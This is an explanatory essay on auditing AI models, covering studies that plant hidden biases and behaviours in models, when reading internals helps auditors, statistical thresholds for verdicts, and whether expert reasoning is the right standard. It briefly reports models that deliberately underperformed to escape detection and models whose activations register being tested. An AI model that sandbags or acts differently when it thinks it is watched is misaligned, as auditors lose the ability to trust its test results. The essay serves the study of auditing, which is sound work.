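This is evidence that reading internals tells an auditor more, and it is relevant when experts can supply only a few cases. But in the last row, a program that read no activations did almost as well when explanations were false, although it had the advantage of knowing what form the rules took. The ten decisions were also random, and an auditor who could change one fact at a time, as in a contrastive pair, would learn more from each question.

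### Audits in specialised fields

Neither *AuditBench* nor CHIVE used domain experts as auditors, so their results don't show what a lawyer or biologist could do with the same tools. The closest study in a specialised field is by Wang and colleagues, who planted three biases in medical models: lower doses for Asian patients, more aggressive treatment for young patients, and a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women. Clinicians advised on the biases, but a language model did the auditing. It saw ten of the medical model's answers, could write medical cases of its own, and received a score from 1 to 5 for how well it described the bias.

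All three tools based on internals helped the auditor find the racial bias. On the age bias, steering towards honesty lowered the auditor's score by 0.21. When the models gave a biased answer, their written reasoning openly used race 79% of the time but age only 9% of the time. The tools therefore helped most where the text already revealed the bias. In one audit, steering made a model mention lithium, a drug that was not in the case. The auditor then looked for a bias about lithium and never tested the patient's age.

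A doctor would probably have thought of age at once, and a pair of cases that differed only in age would have exposed the bias. Experts can supply the hypotheses that these agents lacked, so testing behaviour becomes more powerful and reading internals adds less. The automated auditor also used an average of only 3.4 of its 15 turns when it had no extra tools, so the study understates what questioning alone could achieve.

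### Where internals may still help

The best-supported use of reading internals is to suggest what to test next. One behaviour planted in *AuditBench* was scepticism about regulating AI. On one version of the model, agents found it in one of 16 runs by chatting alone. They found it in eight of 16 when they also had SAE features, some of which concerned AI governance, but two of the questioning tools raised this to 15 of 16. Reading internals can lead an auditor to a good scenario, though here asking more questions did so more reliably.

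In one real audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They read descriptions of its activations, which suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. This led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues reply that a language model could have guessed the cause. They described this behaviour and three others from the same work to two older Claude models, which named the right cause within three guesses at least 60% of the time. The researchers already knew the causes when they described the behaviours, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, an auditor should ask a language model for guesses before paying for a tool that reads activations.

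Reading internals might also help when a model gets every scenario right and the auditor can't tell why. Tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition revealed a method that was not apparent from its correct answers. However, none of these studies measured whether such findings improve an auditor's conclusions. Often a better scenario would be enough, as the altered CDK2 pocket was for AlphaFold 3. The case for reading internals is stronger where nobody can write that scenario, for instance because changing one gene in the input would describe an impossible cell.

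Behavioural tests are least reliable when the model recognises them. *AuditBench* mentions an earlier auditing game in which questioning was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of activations mentioned being tested more often on tests than on real traffic, and less often after they made the tests more realistic. This suggests that the descriptions track something real, but nobody can check them against what the model believed, and they do not show that suspicion changed any answer. An auditor could use them to find the scenarios that look most like tests, rewrite those without changing the facts, and see whether the model's answers change.

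## Reaching a verdict when the model and the experts reason differently

After the tests, the auditor knows which of the model's answers were right and has some evidence of what they depended on. The verdict is straightforward only when the model reached the right answer by using the cue the experts named.

### Four combinations

| Answer | What it depended on | What the auditor may conclude | What to check next |
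|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The experts' cue | The model uses the cue in cases like these | Exceptions to the usual rule |
| Right | Something else | The model uses a shortcut, a cue the experts forgot, or a sound method they don't use | A case where the cue and the other influence lead to different answers |
| Wrong | The experts' cue | The model misjudged the cue's weight or missed an exception, or the answer key is wrong | Whether other experts agree with the key |
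| Wrong | Something else | The model probably has a fault | Whether removing the other influence corrects the answer |

"Something else" means an influence that the auditor has demonstrated, for instance with a contrastive pair. If a probe simply fails to find the experts' cue, the case is undecided. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a model that plays chess at grandmaster level for human concepts such as control of the centre. They could read these concepts with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50–65% from its deeper layers. An auditor looking only at the deeper layers could not have told whether the model had dropped the concepts or stored them in another form.

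A wrong answer based on the right cue needs a different fix from one based on a shortcut. Suppose the payment program attaches an ID to each charge but creates a new ID every time it retries. The bank can't recognise the repeat, so the customer may still pay twice. A model that approves this program because the charges have IDs uses the experts' cue but misses an exception. By contrast, when Gemma misread the random-number function, renaming the parameters nearly eliminated the mistake, which linked the error to the names.

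Written reasoning can also be weaker than the answer it accompanies. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a Harvard Medical School study in which models did well at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the diseases a doctor should consider before reaching it. The researchers graded only what the models wrote, so the result doesn't belong in any row of the table.

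### Setting the threshold before measuring

Methods of extracting a correctness signal from code models ranged from very good to nearly useless, so an auditor who chose one after seeing the results could justify almost any verdict. The auditor should therefore write down in advance the main measure, the layer, the number of scenarios, the passing score and the range of inconclusive scores.

Suppose there are 40 pairs of payment programs, and the model passes a pair if it approves only the version with a usable ID. The experts say that a model that passes 80% of such pairs is too unreliable, and that 95% would be acceptable. If the auditor requires 37 passes out of 40, a model with a true rate of 80% has about a 3% chance of meeting the bar by luck, and a model with a true rate of 95% has an 86% chance of meeting it. Lowering the bar to 36 would raise the weaker model's chance to almost 8%.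 Whether that is tolerable depends on what a double charge costs, so the people who would bear that cost should decide together with the auditor.

An intervention needs its own thresholds for how often it must change the answer, how much more often it must do so than a random perturbation of the same size, and how much it may degrade other answers. If the auditor has to change a threshold later, perhaps because the experts corrected the answer key, the report should give the result under both the old and new thresholds, and the new one should be tested on new scenarios.

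### Wording the finding

A finding should name the model version, the kind of case and the number of cases, and use a verb that matches the test. With invented results for the payment programs:

| Test | Wording the result supports | Wording that claims too much |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | "We could read from layer 20 whether these 80 programs had a payment ID" | "The model understands double charging" |
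| Contrastive pairs | "The model approved only the version with the ID in 38 of 40 pairs" | "The model reviews payment code safely" |
| Intervention | "Replacing these activations changed the verdict in 29 pairs, and a random push changed it in 2" | "The model reasons as a reviewer does" |
| Probe that found nothing | "This probe did not find the ID, though it found a comparable fact" | "The model ignores the ID" |

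If the model passed all 40 pairs, its true failure rate on similar pairs could still be about 7%, since a model with that failure rate would pass all 40 one time in 20.

### When experts are the wrong standard

All of this treats the experts' reasoning as the thing to match, and there is a long-standing case against doing so. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared the predictions of clinicians with those of simple statistical rules. A typical rule multiplies each cue *x* by a fixed weight *w* and adds up the results:

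score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Such rules usually beat the experts, according to *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering* (Bolger, 1995). The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that the rules often do so even when every cue has the same weight.

Bolger points out that the rules often outperform experts by only a small margin, and mainly because they apply the same weights every time. Even a rule whose weights come from an expert's own past judgments tends to outperform that expert. In those cases, the experts had useful cues but combined them inconsistently. An auditor can therefore keep the experts' list of cues without requiring the model to weigh them as the experts do.

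Experts may have an advantage with rare cues. In Meehl's example, a rule predicts a person's movements from their habits in past weeks. A broken leg would override all of those habits, but the rule would not include it. Bolger cites studies of loan officers that offer some evidence that people are good at noticing such cues. Interviews about difficult cases also bring out these cues, so this part of the experts' standard is the best supported.

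In some fields, the cues experts rely on are doubtful. Soil judges in one experiment consulted soil properties that were irrelevant to the categories they were choosing between, though Bolger suggests these may have helped to rule out other possibilities. Life insurers can't easily learn from their decisions, because most claims arrive years later. A review of more than fifty comparisons in clinical psychology found that training improved accuracy but experience made almost no difference. An auditor in such a field has little reason to prefer a senior practitioner's reasoning to the model's.

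### Models that outperform the experts

The objection is stronger when the model is better than any available expert. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human concepts can nevertheless be predicted from its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that humans lacked.

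They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered. If *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations at the same step of the better and worse lines, they looked for a direction *v* that satisfied

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step,

while keeping the sum of the absolute values in *v* as small as possible, so that most of them were zero. They then tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions involving it. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. Of the rest, they dropped another 27.1% because AlphaZero's games did not account for them better than human games did.

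Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles. Together they chose AlphaZero's move, which counted as the correct answer, in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop in the natural way. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, which later allowed it to give up its queen for two lesser pieces. An auditor with a textbook list of chess principles would have marked that plan as an error.

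The evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts is modest. No group practised on other puzzles for comparison, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have started looking for stranger moves. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The paper gives the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, but the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.32 if each concept is one observation. The researchers wrote in an earlier version, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), that their results "show" an improvement, but in the journal they wrote "suggest" and called the study a proof of concept, which fits the evidence better.

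In medicine, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in October 2026 on a system called MAI-DxO, which KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes as simulating a panel of clinicians. The system and the physicians started with a short summary of a case and had to ask for every further fact and test. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

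| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from a medical journal | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians were generalists working alone, and the researchers did not measure what happened to real patients. Another 2026 paper in *Science*, by Brodeur and colleagues, found a smaller gap. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that in that study a language model was right in 67.1% of cases and physicians in 50.0–55.3%.

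Given these results, an auditor can't fault a model just for reasoning differently from a generalist about a hard case. Specialists in the disease would be a better standard, and the patient's eventual diagnosis would be better still. But a high score does not prove that the model's reasons are sound, as AlphaFold 3's handling of ATP showed. To judge an unfamiliar method, an auditor should find cases where it and the experts' method give different answers, and check which is right.

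### What settles the disagreement

In biology, an experiment can often settle such a disagreement. If a model predicts that a molecule will bind to a protein and the experts see nothing that would hold it there, a laboratory can measure the binding. If the model keeps being right in such cases on unfamiliar proteins, the experts' list of features that cause binding is missing something. But the measurement alone won't show what the model relied on.

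In software, if a reviewer objects that a program could charge a customer twice, one double charge proves the reviewer right. Showing that a program is safe takes more than passing tests. A mathematical proof can cover every input, if the engineers have correctly stated what the program should do. Neither tests nor proofs can show whether a change to a public format is worth the trouble it causes other people, so the maintainers' judgment remains the standard for such questions.

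In law, the verdict on a model that reasons differently from experts depends on the model's purpose. Suppose a model predicts the winner of trade-secret cases from the name of the plaintiff's law firm, and does so more accurately than lawyers who study the facts. A lawyer advising the plaintiff on whether to settle could reasonably use that prediction. A judge could not use the choice of firm as a reason to rule for the plaintiff. A court's decision is acceptable partly because of its reasons, which the losing side can appeal against if they are bad and which later courts apply to new disputes.

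The auditor's standard should be the reasons the law permits, under whichever judicial method the auditor has specified, rather than what judges do in practice. Bolger cites a 1975 study in which judges used only a few of the available factors when sentencing.

### Taking findings back to the experts

When a model relies on a factor that the experts did not list, they need to say whether it is legitimate. Their answer can depend on how the auditor asks. For example, experts may think of a medical justification for using a patient's postcode if they hear that the model is accurate, but dismiss it if they hear that the model is faulty. It is safer to mix the factor with several that the model does not use, and ask at least two experts separately whether each should affect the decision, in which direction and in what circumstances.

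If the experts recognise a cue they had forgotten to mention, the auditor adds it to the table and corrects the scenarios it affects. If they reject the cue, the auditor reports a fault, preferably with a pair of cases that demonstrates it. If they can't say, the auditor tries to settle the question with an experiment or patient records. Any revised table needs to be tested on new scenarios, because the auditor used the old results to revise it.

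Barez would take this further in the January 2026 research agenda. An expert who objects to the model's reasoning would tell an AI agent to correct it, and the agent would change the model permanently. The agent would then check that the model's other abilities had survived and that the unwanted influence had not returned indirectly. For example, a model corrected for age bias might still infer age from a patient's date of birth. The agenda is a proposal and contains no results. A permanent change is dangerous if the expert is wrong. In the agenda's example of a patient with a cough after a flight, a correction in favour of jet lag would make the model worse for every later patient.

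### Do explanations help professionals catch errors?

Barez proposes judging explanations by how well they help experts find a model's errors. The main measure is the share of known errors that experts catch with the explanation, compared with the share caught by experts who see no explanation or only the model's written reasoning. The other two measures are how quickly experts find the errors and how often they wrongly flag a correct answer.

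Suppose a model makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases. An explanation raises the share of mistakes that experts catch from 40% to 60%, but it also raises the share of correct answers they wrongly flag from 4% to 10%. The experts then catch 10 more mistakes and raise 57 more false alarms. This may be worthwhile when they are checking cancer diagnoses but not when they are checking spelling corrections.

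The agenda proposes planting the errors so that researchers know how many there are to find. It also warns that experts in a study may say they are satisfied with an explanation that did not help them.

A randomised study of 457 US clinicians had already shown how an explanation can fail this kind of test. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked them to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure. Some of the AI predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The explanations were images that highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray behind the prediction. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time, and the predictions changed this by the following number of percentage points:

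| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points lost with the biased model, a difference small enough to be due to chance, although they should have exposed the model's bias. Highlighted images are a crude kind of explanation, and a description of the bias in medical terms might work better. Until someone tests that with practising clinicians, auditors should not assume that an accurate account of a model's reasoning will protect the model's users.
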